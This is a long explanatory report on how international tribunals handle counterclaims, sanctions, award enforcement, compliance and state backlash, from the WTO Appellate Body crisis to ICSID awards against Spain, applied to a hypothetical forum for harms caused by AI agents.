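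The Perenco tribunal appointed its own expert because it thought the two sides' specialists had become advocates for their clients. The expert took new samples, and both sides could comment on the results. The tribunal first ruled on the pollution in 2015 and issued its final award more than four years later.

Ecuador also did not have to collect payment from the companies, because it owed them much more than they owed it. Its $337 million settlement with Burlington's parent, ConocoPhillips, in 2017 took account of the counterclaim. States without such a debt to offset may find it much harder to collect.

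### What an AI counterclaim would need

A state cannot make a counterclaim until a company has sued it. An AI company that had caused serious damage could avoid a counterclaim by not suing, so counterclaims are no substitute for a forum where victims can bring claims themselves. They could, however, discourage a developer from challenging rules that a government introduced after an accident.

Whether a tribunal can hear a state's counterclaim may depend on the treaty's wording if the company does not agree to it. In *Roussalis v. Romania* (2011), the majority refused to hear one because the treaty covered only disputes about the host state's obligations. A few newer treaties expressly allow counterclaims.

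The damage must also be closely connected to the investment. The oil companies were suing over the same fields they had polluted. If OpenAI sued Australia over a data centre in Sydney, Australia would find it difficult to counterclaim over an agent that the company had run in the United States for its own research. The link would be much stronger if the agent had run in the Sydney data centre, or if Australia had revoked the company's licence because of the breach. Even then, the company suing might be a subsidiary, while its parent had developed and run the agent.

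Australia would also need a national law that made the company liable. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), a tribunal accepted that it could hear a counterclaim over a water company's failure to expand its network, but rejected the claim because international human rights law did not oblige the company to expand it. Ecuador could rely on liability without fault, whereas Services Australia would probably have to rely on negligence, which limits compensation for purely financial loss. Parliament could make developers liable for the cost of investigating and repairing unauthorised access by their agents. It would need to do so before the breach, and companies might challenge the law as unfair treatment.

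Evidence would be easier to get than in a case between states, because the developer would be a party. An independent expert could test its system, much as the expert in the Perenco case took fresh soil samples. But the system's logs may not last for years, as oil in the ground does, so the state would have to ask the tribunal for a preservation order as soon as the company filed its claim, and preferably demand the records under its own law before that.

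Governments can avoid some of these difficulties with contracts. Before letting a foreign developer build a data centre or sell AI to its hospitals, a state could require the company to accept arbitration over any harm its systems cause in the country, including harm from systems it runs elsewhere. The state could then start a case itself, as ICSID's rules already allow under contracts. The state would have the most bargaining power before signing, but a developer with nothing to gain from the contract could refuse.

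## What happens when the losing side ignores the ruling?

International tribunals have no police or bailiffs to collect what a winner is owed, and few winners can deduct it from a larger debt of their own, as Ecuador did. A government that wins at the WTO may restrict trade with the loser, and an investor with an arbitration award can ask national courts to seize the losing state's property. After a human rights ruling, other governments or a UN committee keep asking the state what it has done to comply.

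A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the UN Security Council to act, but the five permanent members have a veto. After the court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the court awarded Britain £843,947 in damages in 1949, but Albania did not agree to pay until 1992, when it settled for $2 million in a deal that also released Albanian gold held in London. If Australia won an ICJ ruling against the United States over the Medicare breach, the United States could also veto any resolution to enforce it.

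### The WTO's sanction

A government that loses a WTO case gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If it misses the deadline, the two sides can negotiate compensation, typically better access to the loser's market for other products. If they fail to agree, the winner can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to suspend concessions, which means withdrawing trade benefits it had promised the loser, for example by raising tariffs. The suspension must be equivalent in value to the trade the winner is losing. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it.

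Governments still use the procedure. Indonesia requested permission this year in a dispute over EU biofuel rules, and the EU formally objected, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), a record from the EU's diplomatic service. (A loser can avoid this stage altogether with an appeal into the void.)

The WTO's rule against compensating past losses also applies when the losing side ignores a ruling, so the winner normally gets no remedy for losses it suffered before the compliance deadline. In 2000 a panel did order Australia to recover all of an illegal subsidy it had paid to a leather company, but other members criticised the ruling and later panels have not followed it.

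### Antigua against the United States

The limits of this sanction are clearest in a case about an online service. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 80,000 people at the time, had developed an internet gambling industry as its income from tourism fell. The United States prosecuted foreign companies that took bets from Americans, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO.

Under the WTO's services agreement, each government lists the markets it will open to foreign suppliers. The United States had listed recreational services, and the panel held that this included gambling. The United States said it had never intended that, an argument Antigua called "disingenuous", according to IP-Watch's *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). In April 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that three American anti-gambling statutes were necessary to protect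 public morals. The United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to foreign and American companies, since another federal law, on horse racing, appeared to let American companies take remote bets.

The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply, and in 2007 a second panel found that it had not. Antigua then asked to suspend concessions worth $3.443 billion a year. In *United States* (2007), the Office of the US Trade Representative replied that the sum was nearly four times the size of Antigua's economy and that the true loss was at most $0.5 million.

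According to the arbitrators' decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), both governments agreed on the basic formula for the figure, which subtracts Antigua's actual exports from the exports it would have had if the United States had complied. But Antigua assumed that complying meant opening the whole American online gambling market, while the United States assumed that it meant opening only betting on horses. The majority accepted the American version, and one arbitrator disagreed.

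The data were poor, partly because Antigua's gambling companies had no legal duty to answer official surveys. The arbitrators complained of "shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties" and made two estimates of their own. One started from a consultancy's figures for industry revenue and the other from the number of jobs lost.

| Antigua's average yearly loss | Based on revenue | Based on jobs |
|---|---|---|
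| Fall in online gambling revenue from the US, compared with 2001 | $304 million | $196 million |
| Without the share lost to competitors in the region | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, at 11% of the total | $18 million | $14 million |
| With growth in American demand | $23 million | $18 million |

The arbitrators rounded the average of the last two figures, $20.5 million, up to $21 million. If they had counted all online gambling, the average would have been $146 million before allowing for growth. The narrow reading of compliance reduced Antigua's award by almost nine-tenths. An AI forum could prevent much of this argument by stating in its original ruling exactly what the loser has to do.

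Tariffs were also a poor way for Antigua to use the $21 million. It bought about $180 million of American goods and services a year, which was less than 0.02% of American exports but nearly half of everything Antigua imported. Higher tariffs would have raised prices for Antiguans with little effect on American exporters. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights. It could sell American copyrighted works without paying royalties, up to $21 million a year, according to Searchlight (2016), a Caribbean newspaper.

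The Dispute Settlement Body gave its permission in January 2013, but by June 2014 Antigua had still not used the sanction, according to IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, thinks such a right may give small countries more leverage but may be difficult and costly to use. One difficulty is that Antigua could not lawfully sell its copies to most of the world, because other countries still have to protect American copyright.

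The two governments have been negotiating ever since. The United States said it had offered "a generous package" of access to other service markets in return for removing gambling from its list, and that only Antigua was blocking the deal. Antigua told the WTO that the offer was worth less than $2 million, less than it had spent on the case, according to IP-Watch (2017). In 2018 its ambassador, Ronald Sanders, put the total loss at $315 million, or $21 million a year for 15 years. The American ambassador called Antigua's demands "extreme" and said that WTO rules do not provide for monetary payments. Antigua then considered asking the WTO's Director-General to appoint a mediator, according to WIC News' *Antiuga and Barbuda confronts USA over trade dispute*.

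Antigua won a case against the United States over internet gaming but had received nothing by January 2025, when Max Hurst, the prime minister's chief of staff, predicted that a settlement would take almost another generation (Jamaica Observer, 2025). The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026).

The WTO only permitted a sanction against the United States and never ordered it to pay Antigua. But governments can agree on payment, as the United States has in other disputes. In 2000 the EU won a case about an American law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years but has not changed the law. In June 2026 it was still filing status reports and the EU was still asking it to resolve the matter, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting,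 23 June 2026* (2026).

Brazil did much better than Antigua in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. In 2009 arbitrators allowed it to impose large sanctions, and any above a set amount could extend to intellectual property. The next year the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, and it paid another $300 million in 2014 to end the dispute. American companies sold a great deal in Brazil and so had reason to press Washington for a settlement, which few had in Antigua's case.

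### Why the formula gives nothing for a privacy breach

Suppose that a treaty required governments to supervise AI developers and copied the WTO's sanction. The United States breaks the treaty, and an American agent copies the medical records of a million Australians. The following numbers are invented. Notifying the patients and repairing the system costs Australia $50 per person, or $50 million. Australia's exports to the United States are worth $30 billion a year, and the breach does not affect them. The WTO formula gives:

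exports if the US had complied − actual exports = $30 billion − $30 billion = $0

Australia could suspend nothing. If the breach also cost an Australian software company $2 million a year in American sales, the formula would allow $2 million a year, which would still not include the harm to patients. Counting actual costs instead of lost exports would not be enough, because the copying happened once, before any ruling, and the WTO does not count past losses. The treaty would have to change both rules for Australia to claim the $50 million.

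A sanction could also reflect the risk created by continued non-compliance. If the lack of supervision raised the annual chance of another such breach by 10 percentage points, the expected cost would be 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million a year, until the United States complied. That would give Washington a continuing reason to act, but the parties would probably dispute the 10-point estimate even more than Antigua and the United States disputed horse racing.

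### Seizing assets after an arbitration award

Arbitration gives the winner a claim to a specific sum, and two treaties help the winner collect it. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 members, national courts can refuse to enforce foreign arbitral awards only on limited grounds, such as the lack of a valid arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy. Under the stricter ICSID Convention, each member must treat the sum awarded as if it came from a final judgment of its own courts, as the law firm Howard Kennedy explains in *The UK Supreme Court clarifies state immunity in ICSID award enforcement*. A winner can use either treaty in several countries at once, wherever the loser has property.

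Awards are harder to collect from states because of state immunity. A court must first recognise the award, which turns it into a local judgment, before officials can seize assets. In March 2026, the UK Supreme Court rejected an argument by Spain and Zimbabwe that their immunity protected them even from recognition (*The Kingdom of Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg S.À.R.L. and another*, 2026). But a state that joins ICSID gives up its immunity only at the recognition stage and keeps its immunity from the seizure of assets, according to the law firm Baker Botts (*UK Supreme Court Confirms Sovereign Immunity Is No Defence*, 2026). In most countries, this protects embassies, military equipment and usually central bank reserves, while property in commercial use is easier to seize.

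Spain has tested these rules more than any other country in recent years. It attracted solar and wind investors with generous subsidies, then cut the subsidies. Many investors brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, and tribunals repeatedly ordered Spain to pay. Unpaid awards totaled more than €2.3 billion by May 2026, including interest and legal costs, according to Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026).

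Spain's main defence is EU law. The EU's top court has ruled that member states cannot validly agree to this type of arbitration with investors from other member states, and Spain says that EU rules on state aid forbid it to pay (The Diplomat in Spain). The defence has worked best inside the EU. Chambers and Partners' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) reports that a Swedish appeal court declared one award against Spain invalid. The arbitration was seated in Stockholm rather than conducted under ICSID, so a national court had the power to strike the award down.

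Courts outside the EU have mostly rejected the argument. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American courts could hear the investors' cases because there was an arbitration agreement, an award and a treaty that might govern the award's enforcement (Transnational Litigation Blog, *The Solicitor General Opposes Cert in Spain v. Blasket*). On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Sovereign Immunity in Flux*. In February 2026 a Singapore court also rejected Spain's claim of immunity over a €290 million award (Hanson 2026, *Singapore Court Upholds €290M NextEra Award Against Spain*).

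Investors have meanwhile been looking for Spanish property to seize. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation in Brussels, collects fees from airlines and passes them on to national operators. Belgian courts ordered the seizure, on behalf of a fund that had won its award in 2019, of €482.4 million that Eurocontrol owed to Spain's state-owned operator, Enaire (The Corner, *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*). In April 2026 a court in The Hague let an investor seize the Dutch headquarters of the Cervantes Institute, Spain's cultural body, over a debt of about $124 million (Hanson (2026), *Hague Court Lets ICSID Creditor Seize Spain-Owned Building*). In August a judge in Washington allowed two investors to pursue Spanish assets to collect an award of more than $156 million, and refused to block their demands for information about what Spain owned (Mealey's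 (2026), *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says*).

Spain first paid a judgment enforcing one of these awards in June 2025, according to the creditor's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2025). The €32 million payment equalled about 1.4% of what was still unpaid a year later. The treaties therefore give a persistent creditor a real chance of payment, even from an unwilling state, but collecting takes years and a great deal of money. A hospital with a modest award against a foreign government would struggle to fund that effort, and it may not be able to sell the award to a specialist. The English High Court held in 2025 that the winner of an ICSID award cannot transfer the right to enforce it, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (*English High Court Rules That Awards Rendered Under the ICSID Convention*).

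### Would an AI company be easier to collect from?

An award is usually easier to enforce against a company than against a state, because companies have no immunity. A large AI developer has bank accounts, offices and paying customers in many countries, and a court can order its banks or customers to pay the creditor instead. The company also needs to borrow money and reassure investors, so it has good reason to pay. If Services Australia won a few million dollars from OpenAI in arbitration, it would probably receive the money without seizing anything.

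The New York Convention requires a written agreement to arbitrate, and both the United States and China apply it only to disputes that are commercial under their own law. An agent's intrusion into a government website may well not qualify. NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, avoided this problem by classifying investors' claims as commercial, and an AI treaty could do the same for its claims.

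An award also binds only the company it names, and the valuable assets may belong to another company in the group. An AI developer may rent much of its computing power, and its most valuable property may be the parameters of its models. A court could hardly auction the parameters of a model dangerous enough to have caused the harm.

A losing company may also run out of money. After a US jury awarded $719 million against the online gaming company Papaya, the company filed for protection under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law for cross-border insolvencies. According to *Papaya Gaming Seeks Chapter 15 Protection* (Mitic, 2026), it wanted to keep operating while it challenged the verdict. A small developer whose AI agent shut down several hospitals might never be able to pay, so a forum would need compulsory insurance or a compensation fund to cover such awards. The one advantage of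 an award against a state is that states rarely cease to exist.

### Supervision by human rights bodies

The European Court of Human Rights leaves enforcement to the Committee of Ministers, on which every member government sits. The losing government submits a plan for paying any compensation, remedying the applicant's situation and preventing similar violations. The committee reviews the more serious cases at quarterly meetings and closes a case when it is satisfied.

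Since 2010 the committee has been able to send a state back to the court for failing to comply, but it has rarely done so. The first case concerned Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician whom Azerbaijan released while the proceedings were under way. The second concerned Osman Kavala, a Turkish philanthropist in prison since 2017. The court ruled in 2022 that Türkiye had failed to carry out its earlier judgment, but Türkiye still did not release him. The committee can even expel a country, but the country's people would then lose access to the court.

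The UN Human Rights Committee has fewer means of enforcing its decisions. It asks the losing state to report within 180 days on what it has done, and one of the committee's members follows up. The committee then grades the response from A, for largely satisfactory action, to E, for rejecting the decision or acting against it, but even an E brings no penalty beyond publicity.

Researchers have tried to measure how often states comply, but they count different things:

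- **UN Human Rights Committee:** The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, reported in 2010 that states had responded satisfactorily to about 12% of the committee's findings of a violation.
- **African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights:** Frans Viljoen and Lirette Louw studied 44 decisions from 1994 to 2004. States had fully complied with six of them, or 14%.
- **Inter-American commission and court:** Fernando Basch and colleagues (2010) examined 462 separate remedies from decisions and settlements in the early 2000s. States fully carried out 36% and partly carried out 14%, leaving half untouched.
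- **European Court of Human Rights:** The European Implementation Network, a group of NGOs, counts "leading" judgments, which reveal a new problem in a country's law or practice. Nearly half of those from the previous ten years were still awaiting full implementation in its recent counts.

The percentages are no basis for ranking the systems. The European figure includes recent judgments that governments are still working on, and a leading judgment may require a new law. Even for a single court, the compliance rate depends on whether researchers count whole judgments or individual orders. Darren Hawkins and Wade Jacoby (2010) counted whole judgments of the Inter-American Court and found full compliance in only 6% of them, with partial compliance in most of the rest. If a state carries out nine of the ten orders in a judgment, that is 90% compliance when counting orders but a failure when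 counting fully implemented judgments.

States in the Inter-American study were much more willing to pay compensation than to investigate and punish those responsible. That is moderately encouraging for AI cases, where a victim would mostly want money. But a forum might also order a government to investigate a developer it regards as a national asset, and the record suggests governments would often not comply with such orders.

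The WTO's record looks much better. Bruce Wilson, then head of its legal affairs division, reviewed more than 100 rulings in 2007 and concluded that losing governments had complied in most cases, usually without sanctions. This may partly reflect what WTO rulings require. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article that high compliance can mean that states promised only what they would have done anyway. An AI treaty with weak duties could therefore have a high compliance rate and still prevent little harm.

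### Do rulings work without force?

Many international lawyers think sanctions explain only a small part of compliance. Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) gives reputation and reciprocity a large role alongside retaliation. A state with a record of breaking its word may find it harder to make agreements, and one that ignores rulings against it can expect others to ignore the rulings it wins.

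Australia's record shows that concern for reputation can lead a state to comply, though not reliably. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's laws against sex between men violated the right to privacy of Nicholas Toonen, a local activist. The federal parliament passed a law that year to override them, and Tasmania repealed them in 1997. The committee could not force either step, but its decision helped a campaign that already had strong support in Australia. In 1997 the committee found that Australia had arbitrarily detained a Cambodian asylum seeker under a policy that both main parties supported. The government rejected the decision and paid no compensation.

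Reciprocity is more dependable in trade, because most governments are sometimes complainants and sometimes respondents. Human rights rulings have almost no reciprocity, since no government responds to another's abuses by mistreating its own citizens. AI would fall between the two. The United States and China both have large AI industries that could harm the other's companies, so each has something to gain from a forum that the other obeys. Australia has few major developers, and the United States would lose little if Australia stopped obeying too. Australia's leverage is access to its market, but it would need to act with other buyers, such as the EU, to avoid Antigua's problem of having a market too small for retaliation to put much pressure on the United States.

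Domestic courts are the best substitute for international enforcement, because governments and companies usually obey their own country's judges. Ángela González Carreño's former husband killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit, and in 2014 a UN committee found that Spain had failed to protect mother and child. Spain refused to act on the committee's decision, but in 2018 its Supreme Court held that the state could not simply disregard it and ordered the state to pay González Carreño €600,000. Few courts in other countries have gone that far.

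American courts need a clear instruction from Congress before they enforce an international tribunal's ruling. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had denied 51 Mexicans on death row their right to help from their consulates, and that it had to review their cases. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that American courts could not enforce the ruling without legislation, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, a few months later. Congress has passed such legislation for ICSID awards, so investors can pursue Spain in Washington. If the United States joined an AI forum without passing a similar law, a hospital in Melbourne could win its case there and still be unable to enforce the ruling in San Francisco.

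## Why do states turn against international tribunals?

When a government ignores a ruling, the tribunal can still hear other cases. Some losing governments go further and try to weaken, leave or disable the tribunal itself, which lawyers call backlash. In the most damaging example, the United States disabled the WTO's standing appeals bench, the Appellate Body, which it had helped to create.

### The American complaint

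WTO members agreed that rulings "cannot add to or diminish" the rights and obligations in their agreements. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) argues that the Appellate Body did both for years. The best example is its rulings on zeroing, a method of calculating import duties.

Dumping means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home, and the importing country may charge an extra duty to cover the difference. Suppose that a machine sells for $100 in its home market, and that the maker sells one in America for $90 and another for $110. (The numbers are invented.) On average there is no dumping. American officials counted the $10 shortfall on the first machine but treated the $10 surplus on the other as zero, which gave a dumping margin of:

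(10 + 0) ÷ (90 + 110) = 5%

The WTO's anti-dumping agreement does not mention zeroing. It calls for a "fair comparison" of prices, but it also requires panels to accept a government's reading of the text if that reading is one of several permissible ones. The Appellate Body ruled against zeroing in 2001, in a case that India brought against the EU, and then in several cases against the United States. Some panels thought these rulings were wrong, and after one openly declined to follow them, the Appellate Body said in 2008 that panels should follow its interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. USTR objects that no WTO agreement contains this phrase, and that the members had reserved for themselves the power to adopt binding interpretations.

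The United States was at least as angry about the Appellate Body's approach to subsidies. WTO rules let a country impose duties on imports subsidised by "a government or any public body". The United States thought that "public body" covered any company a government controls, including China's state-owned steelmakers and banks. In 2011 the Appellate Body held that the company must also possess or exercise governmental authority, which is much harder to prove.

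Other complaints were about procedure. The Appellate Body had 90 days to decide an appeal, but after 2011 it routinely took longer, sometimes more than a year. USTR makes the fair point that delay is especially harmful at the WTO, where the winner gets nothing for past losses. The Appellate Body also let members finish cases after their terms had expired, reviewed facts when it was supposed to consider only law, and gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer.

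The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) considers it undemocratic for Americans to live under "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva". This argument has persisted through several administrations. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials say that limits on WTO rulings protect the United States from rules that Congress has not approved.

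### How good was the complaint?

USTR also argued that the system was unfair to the United States, which had faced 155 disputes, more than a quarter of the total, and lost up to about 90% of those that its opponents pursued. This argument is weak. Kucik calculates in *The Crisis in Geneva* that the US lost 89% of the time, compared with an average of 92% for all members. Respondents usually lose because complaining governments rarely spend years on cases they expect to lose. The United States had also brought 124 disputes by July 2021, more than any other member.

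The US's procedural complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body are stronger. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a study for the US Congress, accept that it arguably exceeded its mandate when it missed the deadline for deciding appeals, which it blamed on complex cases and a shortage of staff. It had a better defence for letting members finish cases after their terms expired, because its own working procedures allowed this and the WTO's dispute rules do not address it. Hart and Murrill note that the US sometimes protested about procedure even after winning, including in cases over Chinese tyres and subsidies to Airbus. This makes it hard to dismiss the whole complaint as resentment at losing.

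The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) calls the report "sophomoric" and suggests that the real aim was to protect the Trump administration's trade barriers. This explains some of the timing, but not why the Obama administration had objected too, or why other WTO members shared some of the concerns.

Both sides are partly right about the central charge, that the Appellate Body invented rules. Governments often leave treaty language vague because they cannot agree on anything clearer, and a judge who has to apply a term like "public body" must give it some meaning. In a 2016 letter, all the living former members of the Appellate Body wrote that a government's disagreement with a decision does not prove that the judges went beyond their mandate. But the Appellate Body could have been more cautious on zeroing. It chose to settle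 the question against the reading of several panels, under an agreement that required it to tolerate more than one reading.

WTO members could also have overruled the Appellate Body. The WTO's founding agreement lets three-quarters of them adopt a binding interpretation of the rules, but they have never done so. They prefer to act by consensus, and the governments that had won the zeroing cases had no reason to join a consensus against those rulings.

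### How one government stopped the appeals

Appointments to the Appellate Body require consensus, so any WTO member can block them. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American on the body. It opposed Kenya's nominee, the law professor James Gathii, in 2014, and blocked the reappointment of South Korea's Seung Wha Chang in 2016, citing "abstract discussions" in Chang's rulings. WTO members still filled those seats with other people. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

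Since December 2019, any losing government has been able to suspend a WTO panel's ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer has enough members to hear cases. The WTO had counted 32 of these appeals "into the void" by April 2025, 11 of them in disputes against the United States, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*. At least three more panel rulings have been appealed this way since, for a total of at least 35.

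The United States made one of those three appeals in February 2026. China had complained about a bonus tax credit that the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives renewable energy projects if they use American steel and enough American components. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) explains that the United States did not deny that the bonus broke WTO rules. It argued only that the credits protected public morals from unfair competition. The panel rejected this argument in January, partly because projects that used foreign steel could still claim the ordinary credit.

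When the United States appealed the WTO ruling on its clean energy subsidies, the Trump administration had already eroded much of the law behind them, according to AFP's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*. The administration was using an appeal to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body to shield a policy it was trying to dismantle. Naidu observes that the quality of a government's legal defence hardly matters when it can keep a measure in place this way.

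Governments that want the Appellate Body restored have also escaped rulings by appealing "into the void", meaning to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty* (Kanth, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the EU appealed a ruling against its duties on Indonesian biodiesel. Indonesia called this inconsistent with the EU's support for binding rulings. The EU replied that Indonesia had done the same in a dispute over raw materials and had refused to join the MPIA, under which some members send appeals to arbitrators. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in November the two appealed against each other in a steel case. Once one side can escape a ruling, the other has little reason to accept the next one. Brazil has proposed that members start by promising not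 to appeal into the void.

Some governments use the threat of an appeal to gain time for a settlement. In July 2026, a WTO panel ruled on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles. Türkiye and China have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone adopting the panel's report, most recently until 17 December.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again and said it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating new rights and obligations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. Brazil can insist on a panel next time, but the United States could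 appeal any ruling to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

WTO members missed their end-of-2024 deadline for reform, and Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) reports no movement on dispute settlement since. In October 2026 they did discuss how to make panel reports final. This would stop members from blocking reports by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, but it would not restore that body. The United States may feel little urgency. It told other members in 2025 that its legal victories often failed to help the industries concerned, and that it was turning to "alternative tools". A country with a large enough market can impose tariffs without a ruling.

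### Appeals without the United States

The EU and other WTO members set up the MPIA in 2020 under Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets members settle disputes by arbitration. The participants maintain a pool of ten arbitrators, and three of them hear each appeal.

*The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025) describes how an appeal works. Shortly before the panel circulates its final report, either side can ask it to suspend its work. The appealing side then has 20 days to file, and the arbitrators have 90 days to decide. Their award binds both sides immediately, without a vote by the other members.

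Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (March 2026) listed 34 participants, including China, Japan, Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom. With the EU's 27 member states also counted, the total is 61 of the WTO's 166 members. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye were not on the list.

Okim and Akpamgbo call the MPIA "more makeshift than evolutionary". The two sides must sign an agreement for each appeal, and they fear that a government that won before the panel might refuse to sign if it expects the arbitrators to overturn the ruling. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes arbitration between participants as mandatory, and a refusal would break a public promise to the other participants. But that promise has had few tests. The arbitrators had issued two awards by July 2025, one on Colombia's duties on frozen fries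 and the other between the EU and China, according to the law firm website International Arbitration (2025).

The EU's case against China was about patents on technology that phones need to connect to mobile networks. Patent owners were suing phone makers in several countries, and Chinese courts had ordered some of the owners to stop their foreign lawsuits or pay heavy daily fines. The panel mostly sided with China. In July 2025 the arbitrators overturned the panel's main finding and held that a WTO member must not frustrate the patent rights that other members protect on their own territory. They gave China 90 days to comply.

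The WTO's intellectual property agreement does not state this duty explicitly. The arbitrators inferred it mainly from a general obligation to "give effect" to the agreement. Their reading is sensible, since patent protection would mean little if a foreign court could block it. But the United States objects to this kind of inference.

China reacted very differently from the United States. It lost on a point that its courts cared about but stayed in the arrangement. In September 2025 it said that it had complied fully, although it did not find the award persuasive. The argument over patents continues, because the EU has brought another case about Chinese courts setting worldwide royalty rates.

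The MPIA is good evidence that many governments want independent appeals even when nobody can force them to accept any. *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Sumana and Van den Bossche, 2025) examines ideas from the WTO's reform talks as possible improvements to the MPIA and concludes that many would weaken appeals. Van den Bossche, a former Appellate Body member, has an obvious interest in the question, but the conclusion is still useful because a compromise that brought the United States back might give the other members less than they have now.

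### Leaving investment arbitration

One government cannot shut down investment arbitration by blocking appointments, because there is no permanent bench and ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, appoints an arbitrator if one side refuses to. States that object have to leave instead. Bolivia left ICSID in 2007, Ecuador in 2010 and Venezuela in 2012, as foreign companies brought claims over their oil, gas and other industries. Honduras left in 2024 while facing a claim for almost $11 billion, which the American company Próspera brought after the country repealed a law on special economic zones.

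These exits barely affected ICSID, which has more than 150 members. Leaving also did not end the states' exposure to arbitration, because a state remains bound by consent it gave before leaving, and many investment treaties allow arbitration elsewhere. Ecuador rejoined in 2021 under a president who wanted to attract investment, but in a 2024 referendum Ecuadorians voted against letting the government agree to investment arbitration in new treaties.

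Richer countries have turned against the system too, usually after becoming respondents. The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investment in energy, including fossil fuels. Italy left it in 2016, and Germany, France and Poland followed in 2023. Britain left in 2025, as did the EU itself. The main objection was that the treaty let companies claim compensation for climate policies. It also has a sunset clause that protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. The British oil company Rockhopper sued Italy in 2017, a year after Italy's exit, and won €190 million in 2022 over a refused offshore permit. (An annulment committee cancelled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator's appointment.)

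Backlash can also come from a rival court. Achmea, a Dutch insurer, had won €22 million from Slovakia in arbitration over limits on health insurers' profits. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that arbitration clauses like the one Achmea used, in treaties between member states, are incompatible with EU law, because arbitrators might have to interpret EU law without being able to refer questions to the court. In 2020, 23 member states signed an agreement to end the investment treaties between them, and in 2021 the court extended its ruling to the Energy Charter Treaty. An AI forum that interpreted the EU's AI Act might face the same objection.

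### Pressure on human rights courts

In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, ruled for Mike Campbell and 77 other white farmers in Zimbabwe. Individuals could bring cases to the tribunal at the time. Zimbabwe's government had taken the farmers' land without compensation and barred them from challenging this in court, and the tribunal found that the policy amounted to racial discrimination. Zimbabwe refused to comply and lobbied its neighbours. In 2010 the region's leaders told the tribunal to take no new cases and did not reappoint judges whose terms were ending. They later adopted a protocol under which only states could bring claims. In 2018, years after individuals had lost access, South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by taking part in these decisions.

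By March 2025, only twelve states had ever made the declaration that lets individuals sue them at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, and five of them had withdrawn it: Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew in April 2020, a week after the court told it to suspend an arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, a presidential candidate. All five countries still belong to the court, but their citizens can no longer bring cases to it directly.

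European governments have so far mostly tried to change the Strasbourg court's rulings without leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, including Denmark and Italy, published a letter arguing that the court had stretched the convention too far in cases about deporting foreign criminals. By December, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members had signed a statement with similar concerns. Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general, had warned against politicising the court. In Britain, the Conservative Party and Reform UK want to leave the convention.

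An earlier dispute did not lead Britain to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners was unlawful, and successive British governments refused to repeal it. Britain then used its turn chairing the Council of Europe to push for reform. This led to a protocol, in force since 2021, which adds a reminder to the convention that states have the main responsibility for protecting rights and some discretion in how they do it. The change was modest, but it gave an unhappy government a concession to present at home.

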